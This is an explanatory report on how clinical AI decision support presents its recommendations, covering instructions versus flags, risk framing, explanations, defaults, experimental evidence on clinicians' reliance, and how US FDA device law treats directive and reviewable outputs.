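# Regulating How Clinical AI Presents Its Recommendations

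## What does it mean to regulate presentation as well as accuracy?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease in a particular patient. The first such programs, built in the 1970s, were slow and poorly connected to other hospital systems (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020, *An overview of clinical decision support systems*). Today most CDS runs at the point of care, often inside the electronic health record, where physicians see it as a drug-interaction warning, a reminder that a test is due, a set of suggested orders or a list of possible diagnoses. Some systems apply if-then rules that people wrote from guidelines and published studies. Others use machine learning to find statistical patterns in patient data, and their logic is harder for physicians to follow. By 2017 about 40% of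 American hospitals had advanced decision support.

How patients fare depends partly on how clinical software presents its answers, as well as on whether those answers are right. Someone has to choose the output's wording, order, emphasis, number format, timing, defaults and stated confidence, and these choices make up its presentation. Two products can compute the same stroke risk, but one may show a percentage while the other shows an instruction to prescribe. Regulating presentation as well as accuracy means setting rules for what appears on the screen in addition to checking the computation.

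### What a regulator looks at before sale

Many countries treat software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as a medical device, which an outside body must check before the maker may sell it. In the United States, that body is usually the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the maker applies by sending it a marketing submission.

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists what a maker's submission should contain. The maker should describe what the device does, who will use it and how much of the work it automates compared with ordinary care. It should also explain where the training and test data came from, how the model works and how well it performed, generally on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. The submission should include the instructions and show the user interface, through drawings, sample reports or a recorded video, so that reviewers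 can see what information users get, when they get it and in what form. If a hospital can adjust the display, for example by moving an alert threshold, the maker should describe how that might affect users' decisions.

American reviewers see the screen, but looking at it is different from measuring what physicians do when they use it. In an August 2026 discussion paper, FDA's device center described the traditional core of software evaluation as extensive testing across a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The passage appears in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

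### One estimate, four displays

An invented case shows what such testing can miss. A woman of 74 has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. The condition goes with a 2.4-fold risk of stroke, according to a slide set on the American Heart Association's *2023 ACC/AHA/ACCP/HRS Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (2023). Anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, lower that risk and raise the risk of serious bleeding. A model reads her record and estimates her chance of a stroke in the coming year at 5%. The developer could put any of these in front of her physician:

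- **A.** An instruction: "Start an anticoagulant."
- **B.** A ranked list with a reason beside each entry: an anticoagulant, then an implant that closes off the part of the heart where clots tend to form, then no treatment and a review in six months.
- **C.** A flag: "Elevated stroke risk."
- **D.** A number, stated either as a 5% chance of a stroke within the year or as a 95% chance of none.

The instruction is a directive output, which tells the user what to do. The flag and the number are descriptive outputs, which report a finding or a risk and leave the user to decide what to do. The ranked list is somewhere between the two because it names actions but leaves the physician to pick one.

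*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction, using the terms "prescriptive" and "descriptive". Participants handled calls to a fictitious crisis line and saw a model's output worded either as an instruction, "our model thinks you should call for police help", or as a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". The flag appeared in exactly the cases where the other version recommended police, yet clinicians followed a biased model's instructions and ignored its flags. Hammaad Adam, the lead author, explains in MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a flag lets readers form their own interpretation.

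To test the stroke model's accuracy, a tester finds 1,000 past patients to whom the model gave a 5% chance of stroke and counts how many had one. If 50 did, the model is well calibrated at that level. A common summary measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a stroke, 0 for none), so lower is better. Each of the 50 patients who had a stroke contributes (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, and each of the other 950 contributes (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025, for an average of 0.0475. If the model instead reports a 95% chance of no stroke, every gap stays the same size, so the score is still 0.0475.

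Displays A, B and C also need a cut-off, say 2%, above which the software recommends treatment or raises the flag. If all three use the same cut-off, the same patients get the instruction, the list headed by an anticoagulant, or the flag, depending on the display. The hits, misses and false alarms are therefore the same too. The calculation doesn't take the display into account, so all four versions of the product get the same score.

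The four displays differ to some extent in content as well as presentation. Only the two wordings of D are logically the same statement. The instruction and the flag leave out the number, and the list adds reasons. The instruction also includes a judgment that the percentage does not, that for this patient the strokes prevented outweigh the bleeding caused. Suppose she had a brain hemorrhage last year at another hospital and her record omits it. The 5% can still be a fair estimate of her stroke risk while "start an anticoagulant" is dangerous advice, and a test of stroke predictions does not measure bleeding risk. These differences in content make the regulator's problem worse, because the developer can generate every one of these displays from the same estimate and cut-off without changing the model or its reported performance.

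Description also involves judgment, since somebody decided that 5% counts as "elevated". *Owning Decisions*, a 2024 philosophy paper on AI decision support, argues more generally that descriptive systems do not supply value-free information and can pass on a bias toward certain goals to the person deciding.

### From the estimate to the decision

Trials provide little evidence that good advice takes effect by itself. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, from 2018, reports modest average gains in how far clinicians follow guidelines. Some trials found large improvements, others found little or no change, and a few found unintended harm. The systems differed in much besides their screens, so this variation can't be used to measure how much presentation matters. It does mean that a regulator can't determine a tool's effect from its accuracy alone.

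Psychology offers two more specific reasons why the same estimate might lead to different prescriptions. One is the framing effect, a change in decisions caused by describing the same facts differently. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic paper *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981) demonstrated reversals of preference in problems about money and about human lives. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) showed the effect in medicine. Physicians, like patients and students, found lung surgery more attractive when they read the chance of living than when they read the chance of dying. The two versions of display D differ in the same way.

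Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where the clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. Prescribing to the woman with the unrecorded hemorrhage because the software recommended it would be an error of commission. An error of omission might involve a man whose estimate is 1.9%, just under the cut-off, so no flag appears and his physician never mentions stroke. FDA adds that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because there is less time to consider anything else.

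The literature contains arguments both for and against giving clinicians instructions rather than numbers. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* lists "actionable recommendations" among the features of the most effective decision support, along with delivery at the time and place of the decision. Sutton and colleagues advise designers to avoid prescriptiveness, to protect clinicians' skills and autonomy. Both can be right, because an instruction that physicians follow more readily helps when it is correct and does harm when it is wrong. The usual goal is therefore appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. These two outcomes need to be measured separately, because a display can improve one while worsening the other.

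FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, took a similar approach. It tied risk to both how strongly a tool directs the user and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. FDA states on its page for the paper that the text does not communicate proposed or final expectations.

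### The choices a designer makes

Directiveness is one setting among many. The table lists the main ones, with the stroke model as the example.

| Choice | What the designer settles | In the stroke example |
|---|---|---|
| Directiveness | Whether the output names an action | "Start an anticoagulant" or "Elevated stroke risk" |
| Gain or loss wording | Which side of the outcome to state | 95% without a stroke or 5% with one |
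| Number of options | One course of action or several | The drug alone, or the drug, the implant and watchful waiting |
| Order | What comes first, and on what grounds | By expected benefit, by cost or by alphabet |
| Number format | Percentage, frequency or comparison | 5%, 1 in 20, or a multiple of the average risk |
| Stated confidence | Whether to show uncertainty | "5%" or "5%, plausible range 3% to 8%" |
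| Explanation | Which reasons to show, and how many | None, or her age and blood pressure |
| Timing | When the output appears, and whether it interrupts | A pop-up during prescribing, or a line in the chart before the visit |
| Pre-filled defaults | What follows if the physician simply clicks through | An empty order form, or one with drug and dose already entered |

Sutton and colleagues report that systems differ widely in how they display drug-interaction warnings. Some interrupt the physician, others wait in the background, and no standard determines which alerts should interrupt. Clinicians who see too many trivial alerts start to dismiss all of them, including important ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. A pop-up that works well in a one-week trial could therefore work badly after a year.

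The settings interact. A ranked list appears to offer a choice, but it may work much like an instruction if the order form is already filled in with the first entry and its dose. The manufacturer also does not fully control how recommendations are presented. Adam and colleagues point out that risk scores resemble the flags in their study until an institution maps the scores to actions, as some American courts have done with scores for pretrial release. A hospital could turn a vendor's display D into display A in the same way, by adopting a protocol that gives an anticoagulant to every patient with a risk above 2%.

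### Disclosure, form and evidence of effect

A regulator of how clinical AI presents its recommendations can impose at least three distinct requirements on the maker: disclosing information, using a particular form of display, and providing evidence of how the display affects decisions.

Disclosure means giving users certain facts. Much of it is done through labeling, which in US law covers the label itself and all "written, printed, or graphic matter" on a product or accompanying it. According to FDA's *Device Labeling*, the agency interprets "accompanying" liberally, so brochures and instruction books count even if they reach the buyer separately from the device. In its 2025 draft, FDA treats labeling as only one part of the user interface and suggests that makers might include a model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, training data, performance and limits. A more demanding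 type of disclosure, transparency of basis, requires giving users the information they need to review the grounds of a recommendation themselves. For the stroke model, that would include the inputs, the studies behind the estimate and any gaps in the patient's record. All of this is useful to a physician who has time to read it, but a maker can comply by attaching the same documentation to either the instruction or the percentage.

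A rule about form specifies what kind of output may appear or how it must look. The regulator might forbid single instructions, or require a risk to be stated both as a 5% chance of an outcome and as a 95% chance of avoiding it. Such rules are easy to check because an inspector needs only to see the screen. But to write them, the regulator must already know which form leads to better decisions, and a designer could follow the letter of a rule that favors lists while still steering clinicians with a pre-filled order form.

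A regulator that demands evidence of effect lets the maker choose the design but requires evidence of what users do with it. One established version is human factors validation, in which representative users perform critical tasks with the final device to show that its design does not lead to dangerous use errors. A presentation test goes further by holding the AI's output constant, varying how it is shown, and measuring how users' decisions change. For the stroke model, testers could randomly assign physicians to displays A to D and give them all the same patients.

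These demands can appear together in a single text. In its 2026 guidance on which decision support software falls outside device regulation, FDA asks that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation (disclosure), treats a list of options more leniently than a specific directive (form), and says that some developers "may need to perform usability testing" (evidence). FDA's example of an acceptable list, a set of prioritized treatments for atrial fibrillation, is very close to display B.

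Evidence is the most expensive of the three to produce, and it is the only one that requires a regulator to define a good result. If display A leads more physicians to prescribe an anticoagulant than display D does, it helps patients who need the drug but endangers those who would bleed. Somebody therefore has to decide, before the test begins, which patients in it should get the drug.

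## How much does presentation change what clinicians decide?

In experiments, presentation can change clinicians' decisions considerably, but how much depends on which feature of the display changes. Researchers have studied the wording of risks the longest, while the evidence on pre-filled orders is closest to real practice. The evidence on instructions and flags matters most for regulating directive outputs, but it comes largely from one experiment.

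### Survival, mortality and relative risk

In the lung cancer experiment that McNeil and colleagues reported in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, 75% of participants overall chose surgery over radiation when they read about survival, and 58% did when they read about deaths. The participants were 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients, who were asked to imagine having the disease. Macchi and Zulato (2021) reprint the wording in *Numbers do not add up!*. In the mortality version, 10 of 100 surgical patients die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years, against 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. In the survival version, 90, 68 and 34 surgical patients are alive at the same points, against 100, 77 and 22 for radiation. In both versions, surgery carries more risk at first, but more surgical patients are alive at five years.

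The gap among physicians may have been wider. *Puzzle*, a teaching page on the experiment, reports 84% versus 50%, though it calls the physicians surgeons. They were choosing for themselves as if they were the patients, which differs from treating someone else.

Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, a third of them in medicine, and found an even larger gap, 81% against 20%. When asked to explain their choices, some students who had read the mortality version complained that the numbers were wrong. They had mistaken the running totals of 10, 32 and 66 deaths for new deaths in each period, and added them to get 108 deaths among 100 patients. In a further experiment, Macchi and Zulato gave the deaths period by period (10, then 22, then 34), and the framing effect disappeared. Part of medicine's best-known framing effect may therefore come from misreading the numbers.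 That is still an effect of presentation, but a clearer number format might remove it without anyone having to decide whether survival or death is the fairer word.

The evidence on relative risk is more consistent. Suppose an anticoagulant would cut the yearly stroke risk of the woman in the earlier example from 5% to 2%. A developer could describe this as a 60% reduction, a reduction of 3 percentage points, or one stroke prevented for every 33 patients treated for a year. Across about thirty experiments, readers viewed a treatment more favorably when they saw the relative figure, although the size of the effect varied a lot with the exact wording.

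I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) describes a trial in which doctors were as prone to framing effects as patients. A systematic review, *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, lists what appears to be the same trial, by Perneger. It reports that the odds of a favorable opinion of a new drug were 4.40 times as high with a relative reduction in mortality as with plain descriptive information, and 4.55 times as high with a relative extension of survival. The number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one death had a much smaller effect, making the odds 1.79 times as high. According to I.M. Matters, participants decided most accurately when they saw absolute survival, absolute mortality and the relative reduction together.

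Asking clinicians for their opinion of a drug doesn't directly measure what they would prescribe. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) measured both beliefs and decisions in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*. They showed 51 oncologists three invented patients with advanced lung cancer and asked how long each would live, whether to refer the patient to palliative care and whether to discuss care planning. The oncologists then saw one sentence from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again. The sentence gave life expectancy in months, compared the patient with the oncologist's other patients, or did both.

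At the start, 55% of the oncologists' estimates were accurate, meaning within a third of a benchmark. That share rose by 27 percentage points when they saw a prognosis as a range in months, and by 33 when they also saw how it compared with other patients' prognoses. The comparison alone added only 2 points, which could easily be chance. But part of this result was almost inevitable, because the range in months was centered on the benchmark itself. An oncologist who copied it would score as accurate, whereas a comparison such as "a poor prognosis" gave no number to copy.

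Across all the displays, referrals to palliative care changed by 0.7 percentage points and care planning by 1.3. The sample was small, and about half of it came from the lead author's professional contacts. Still, the experiment suggests that changing what clinicians believe does not necessarily change what they do.

### Instructions and flags

In 2021, Adam and colleagues ran the main experiment on directiveness, the crisis-line study described earlier. They recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight call summaries about men in a mental health emergency and chose whether to send medical help or the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was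 Muslim.

One group of 102 clinicians worked without AI. The other four groups, of 79 to 90 clinicians each, saw advice from a biased or an unbiased model, worded as either an instruction or a flag. The researchers made the biased model by training GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short example sentences until it recommended calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The table gives the clinicians' results as odds ratios.

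| What clinicians saw | Calling police when the model pointed to police | Calling police for African-American men, compared with white men | Calling police for Muslim men, compared with men of unstated religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Instructions, unbiased model | 2.74 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Instructions, biased model | 2.82 | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Flags, unbiased model | 1.57 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
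| Flags, biased model | 0.87 | 1.12 | 0.79 |

If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, the odds ratio of 2.82 for the biased model's instructions raises that to 55%, and the ratio of 0.87 for its flags lowers it to 27%. Clinical experience gave little protection, since non-experts reacted in much the same way, with ratios of 3.82 for instructions and 0.99 for flags.

Adam and colleagues analyzed each group separately, so their tables do not include a direct test of instructions against flags, but the reported confidence intervals allow a rough comparison. The drop in clinicians' adherence to the biased model, from 2.82 to 0.87, is much too large to attribute to chance. The fall in the disparity for African-American men, from 1.54 to 1.12, could well be chance, while the fall for Muslim men, from 1.49 to 0.79, is somewhat less likely to be. The experiment's evidence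 that flags prevent discrimination is therefore weaker than its evidence that clinicians follow instructions more than flags.

Flags also seem to have weakened the unbiased model's influence, from 2.74 to 1.57. It is unclear whether this was a loss, because the study measured adherence and unequal treatment, not how often clinicians sent the right kind of help. The displays also differed when the model favored medical help, with one group reading a recommendation for it and the other seeing no flag. The biased model favored police help more often overall, and the researchers suggest this may be why clinicians found its flags unreasonable and ignored them.

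Few others have studied the question. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI advice to clinicians, each with at least 30 participants, found in a search that ended in May 2025. Only two were about communication style. One found that clinicians agreed more with prescriptive than with descriptive advice, the result Adam and colleagues reported. The other found that assertive wording improved some of clinicians' attitudes toward the system, which is weak evidence about their decisions.

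A newer experiment, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), had less clear-cut results. It tested decision support for treating injured children, where a team may have a minute or two to decide on a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers from six American health systems worked through 12 narrated cases against a countdown. In three cases they had no AI. In another three, a display collected the vital signs and examination findings as they came in. In the remaining six, the same display also showed risk predictions and recommendations at the end of the narration. The researchers simulated the AI and deliberately made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

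Without AI, participants made the right decision about 55% of the time. Compared with no AI, the odds of a right decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations. They were 1.26 times as high with information alone, but that gain was too small to distinguish from chance. This does not establish that adding recommendations works better than giving information alone, because a direct comparison of the two displays gave an odds ratio of 1.44 with an interval from 0.96 to 2.14, which is compatible with anything from no difference to a doubling of the odds. The display with recommendations also had more content, so even a clear difference would not have been an effect of wording.

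The wrong recommendations caused surprisingly few errors. Participants stayed long enough to see one on 71 occasions. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one on only two of those, and gave a wrong first answer after seeing the recommendation on another six. Timing probably explains much of this. In about half of all decisions, participants had picked an answer before they heard the examination findings, and in about a third of the decisions with a correct recommendation, they had moved on to the next case before it appeared. In the crisis-line experiment, by contrast, participants received the advice at the same time as the case.

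### Explanations and lists

Explanations are supposed to help clinicians notice when an AI's advice is wrong. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a test of this that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. Jabbour's team gave case descriptions of patients with respiratory failure to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. An AI model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. For some cases, the researchers substituted deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

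On their own, clinicians diagnosed 73% of the conditions correctly. The standard model raised that by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. That difference of about two points was not statistically significant, but the interval (from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better) includes the possibility that heatmaps protect modestly against biased models. Some heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density, and clinicians still followed the model.

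These figures imply that, without heatmaps, the tool's average benefit would disappear if about 20% of patients received biased predictions, since 0.8 × 2.9 roughly equals 0.2 × 11.3. With heatmaps, it would disappear at about 33%. Both percentages are very uncertain, but they show why an explanation could be worth having even if it fails to reveal the model's errors.

Later evidence on image explanations is not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with an explanation added, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Of the 13 studies in which Jackson and colleagues could compare clinicians' performance with and without explanations,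 five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

The record may be mixed partly because explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which explanations led clinicians to accept more correct advice, and three in which explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong. Some experiments can't detect that harm because they include no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), for example, used only cases in which the advice was correct.

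Language models can explain their output in words, which may be easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, all given the same 20 cases. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis. The ranges in the table cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

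| Output | Model's diagnosis correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first entry) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

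The list did worst, even though some people regard options as safer than a single answer and medical training encourages physicians to consider several diagnoses so that they don't fix on the first one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so radiologists stop considering others. A list of treatments might not have the same effect.

Regulators have good reason not to base a rule on this result yet, because the researchers used a different prompt for each format, and the prompts changed the model's answers as well as their layout. After the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, clinicians shown step-by-step reasoning still had odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times those of clinicians shown the diagnosis alone and 2.8 times those of clinicians shown the list. But when the researchers kept only the cases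 in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. That restriction also removed many of the cases in which AI could have made a difference.

The figures for wrong advice are also uncertain because they come from so few cases. Based on 20 cases and the accuracy rates in the table, there were four when the model showed its reasoning, five when it gave only a diagnosis and seven when it gave a list, and some of the cases differ between formats. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of late 2026, and Spitzer and colleagues think lists may suit a more accurate model.

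### Stated confidence and timing

Little research has tested how clinicians respond when an AI reports its confidence. Jackson and colleagues found two studies that did. In one, the information improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the system reported high certainty, possibly because they stopped checking. In the other, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the system reported low certainty. Both studies concern the system's certainty in its answer, which is different from the range around an estimate such as a 5% stroke risk.

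A developer can also describe a system's general track record in more than one way. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, from 2026, applied the old framing manipulation to AI. Some participants learned what percentage of the system's recommendations were wrong, others learned what percentage were right, and a control group learned neither. The main finding, given in the title, is that warning people about errors reduces the bias they pick up from the system. A rule requiring developers to disclose accuracy would allow both "wrong 10% of the time" and "right 90% of the time", so the difference is worth testing with clinicians.

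To reduce over-reliance, a system can require clinicians to make a provisional decision before they see the AI's advice, or it can delay the advice. According to the research that Mastrianni and colleagues review, either method can make people accept fewer recommendations, including fewer correct ones, and people find such systems less useful. One experiment found that people who were not experts in the task answered faster under time pressure when the advice came first, with similar accuracy.

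Spitzer and colleagues cite diagnostic research in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians received them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterward. This fits the trauma experiment, where late recommendations seldom changed anyone's mind in either direction. Jackson and colleagues mention a similar problem in hospitals that have deployed AI, where clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgment, and patient outcomes did not change.

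Few studies have directly compared showing clinicians AI advice before and after they give their own answer; Jackson and colleagues found one. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians answered first and consulted the AI afterward. This design can show whether physicians revise their answers, but not whether the same advice would have worked better earlier. For now, the most reasonable reading is that timing mainly changes how much weight clinicians give advice, whether it is good or bad.

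### Pre-filled orders

The best evidence from actual practice comes from a prescribing screen, which is simpler than AI. In January 2012, the University of Pennsylvania changed its electronic health record so that internal medicine physicians initially saw only generic drugs when prescribing, instead of brand-name and generic drugs together. Physicians who wanted to prescribe a brand had to opt out. Family medicine physicians kept the old screen and served as the comparison group.

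Medical Xpress (2014) reports the results for 38 attending physicians and 166 residents. Compared with family medicine, their rate of generic prescribing rose 5.4 percentage points overall, 10.5 points for beta-blockers (a class of heart drug) and 4.0 points for statins. Physicians were not randomly assigned to the two screens, so other differences between the departments could have contributed. But the prescriptions were real, and the physicians could always override the default.

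Later the health system tried a different default. According to Penn Medicine, the software changed every prescription to an equivalent generic, if one existed, unless the physician ticked a box labeled "dispense as written". CHIBE's *Changing EHR Default Options Increases Generic Prescribing* (2016) reports that the generic rate immediately rose from 75% to 98%. This 23-point rise is not strictly comparable with the earlier 5.4-point figure, because it is a change over time across a whole health system rather than a difference from a comparison group. Even so, the gap is large for two designs that both favored generics and allowed an opt-out. Mitesh Patel, who led the research, said that defaults are powerful but "have to be well-designed to achieve the intended goals".

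The influence of defaults is one of the better-supported effects of presentation, with two sets of field data behind it. But both sets come from one institution and involve an unusually easy decision. A generic is meant to be interchangeable with the brand, so the default was right for almost every patient, and the studies provide little evidence about what happens when a default is wrong. A pre-filled anticoagulant order would be wrong for some patients, such as the woman with the unrecorded hemorrhage, and these results don't show how many physicians would sign it anyway.

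### From experiments to practice

Most of the other results come from artificial settings. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated or laboratory conditions and two in real clinics. The effect of presentation could be larger or smaller on a ward than in a vignette.

There are reasons to expect smaller effects in practice than in vignettes, where the AI's output may be a large part of what the clinician knows. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 paper on physicians' difficulty in learning from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions, points out that clinicians normally know the patient's history, other illnesses and the course of the disease, and can choose among more than two actions. Any of these could weaken the effect of the AI's wording.

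Siminoff and Fetting looked for framing effects in real breast cancer treatment decisions involving 100 patients and their physicians. They expected patients who heard negatively framed outcomes to choose more aggressive treatment, but found no significant association between framing and choice. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the physicians tended to frame outcomes in similar ways, which left little variation to study, and because patients shared in the decisions. The study does suggest that the wide gaps in the lung cancer experiments are a poor guide to what happens in a consultation.

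Other features of practice could make clinicians more likely to follow an instruction. Some participants in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment worried that ignoring a recommendation could cause distrust within the team or have legal consequences. A surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency. Respondents to an anonymous online survey face none of that pressure. Most experiments are also too short to show whether trust grows or alert fatigue sets in.

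Few experiments change only the presentation. McNeil and colleagues came close, since both of their descriptions contained the same facts. Adam and colleagues used the same model output for instructions and flags. But the fuller display in the trauma experiment added recommendations and risk figures, the oncologists who saw no number had less information than those who did, and GPT-4 gave different diagnoses in different formats. A developer can still use those three comparisons to learn which product works better, but they are less useful to a regulator who wants to know whether the wording alone caused the harm.

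Even a clear result with one model may not hold for another. Suppose that physicians who see an instruction follow it 95% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, while those who see a flag act on it 75% of the time when it is right and 25% when it is wrong. Suppose also that there are only two possible actions, so rejecting wrong advice means making the right decision. If the model is right in 90% of cases, physicians who see the instruction decide correctly in 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5% of cases, and those who see the flag in 75%. If the model is right in only 60% of cases, the figures are 73% with the instruction and still 75% with the flag. The two are equal when the model is right about 64% of the time.

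These percentages are invented, but whenever one display makes clinicians accept more of both right and wrong advice, which display is better depends on the model's accuracy. The safer display for a mediocre model can be the worse one for a more accurate successor. The better display can also differ between groups of patients if the model is less accurate for some of them, and an average over all patients would hide that difference.

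## Does US device law treat an instruction differently from information a clinician can check?

US device law treats the two differently, mainly in determining whether software is a medical device at all. Software that gives clinicians a list of options and shows them the basis for it can fall outside the device rules altogether. Software that tells them what to do generally can't, although since January 2026 FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules against some products that give a single answer. In either case, a developer who stays outside the rules doesn't have to show how clinicians respond to the output.

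### What Congress excluded

The distinction goes back to the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016. As FDA explains, the act excluded certain decision support software from the definition of a device. The exclusion is now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which anyone can read on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site. FDA divides it into four criteria. Software is non-device CDS only if its maker intends it:

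1. not to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph (ECG);
2. to display, analyze or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease; and
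4. to enable that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the intent is not for the professional to rely primarily on any of them.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern what goes into the software, and a product that fails either one is a device however it presents its output. If the stroke model from the earlier example takes the woman's atrial fibrillation from a cardiologist's note, it can still qualify as non-device software because the note is medical information. If the model read the ECG tracing itself, it would be a device whichever of the four displays it used. FDA gives a similar example in which software that analyzes an image to produce a prioritized list of possible diagnoses is still a device, even though a list is the favored form of output.

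Criterion 3 also covers only recommendations to professionals, so if the woman saw the same output on her own phone, the software would be a device however it worded the advice. Other FDA policies leave some patient software unregulated. But according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA proposed leniency for certain patient-facing decision support in drafts before 2022 and has left it out of both final versions since.

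Congress wrote the whole exclusion in terms of intention. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) stresses that much therefore depends on what a maker claims in its advertising and labeling. A court or regulator can also judge intention partly from the product, and FDA considers what the software displays under its guidance.

### Lists, directives and the single-answer exception

FDA's guidance sets out how the agency interprets the criteria. It is not legally binding, and "should" in the text means a recommendation. FDA issued the current version on January 6, 2026, replacing the September 2022 version, and reissued it on January 29 with a small correction.

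Under criterion 3, FDA accepts software that gives a professional patient-specific information and options to inform or influence a decision. The software must not provide "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", and its maker must not intend it to replace or direct the professional's judgment. Acceptable outputs include lists of treatments, prioritized lists, lists of possible next steps, order sets from which a clinician chooses, reminders about preventive care and warnings about drug interactions.

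Some of the software that FDA accepts tells physicians what to do or avoid without offering alternatives. One product alerts a physician to a duplicate test order and advises canceling it. Another warns that a patient with asthma should not get a certain type of beta-blocker. FDA seems to treat these traditional safety checks as a separate category, so the grammar of the output is not enough to determine whether software meets criterion 3.

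The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives one answer. FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion) if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets the criteria. FDA's seven examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider, software that assigns patients with chronic back pain to one care pathway, and software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant.

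FDA pairs these with ten variants that would not get the exception, nearly all for reasons unrelated to presentation. Each has a problem with the data the software uses or the urgency of the decision. For example, the antibiotic software loses the exception because it analyzes spectroscopy data, and the back pain software because it handles acute injuries. Only one variant refers to how definite the output is, and it also analyzes images or signals. The examples give developers little guidance on how strongly to word a single recommendation, beyond FDA's repeated description of an output for a professional "to consider" or to review, revise and finalize.

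It is also hard to tell when the exception applies. Covington notes that FDA does not define how developers should determine that a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. FDA's antibiotic example is puzzling, since more than one drug would be reasonable for many infections. In slides for a town hall about the guidance, FDA described the policy as covering functions "that provide one clinically appropriate output", which is a looser condition than the one in the guidance. Software that picks one of three reasonable drugs would meet the condition on the slides but not the one in the guidance, which requires that only one option be appropriate. The slide may just be shorthand, though the antibiotic example fits its wording better.

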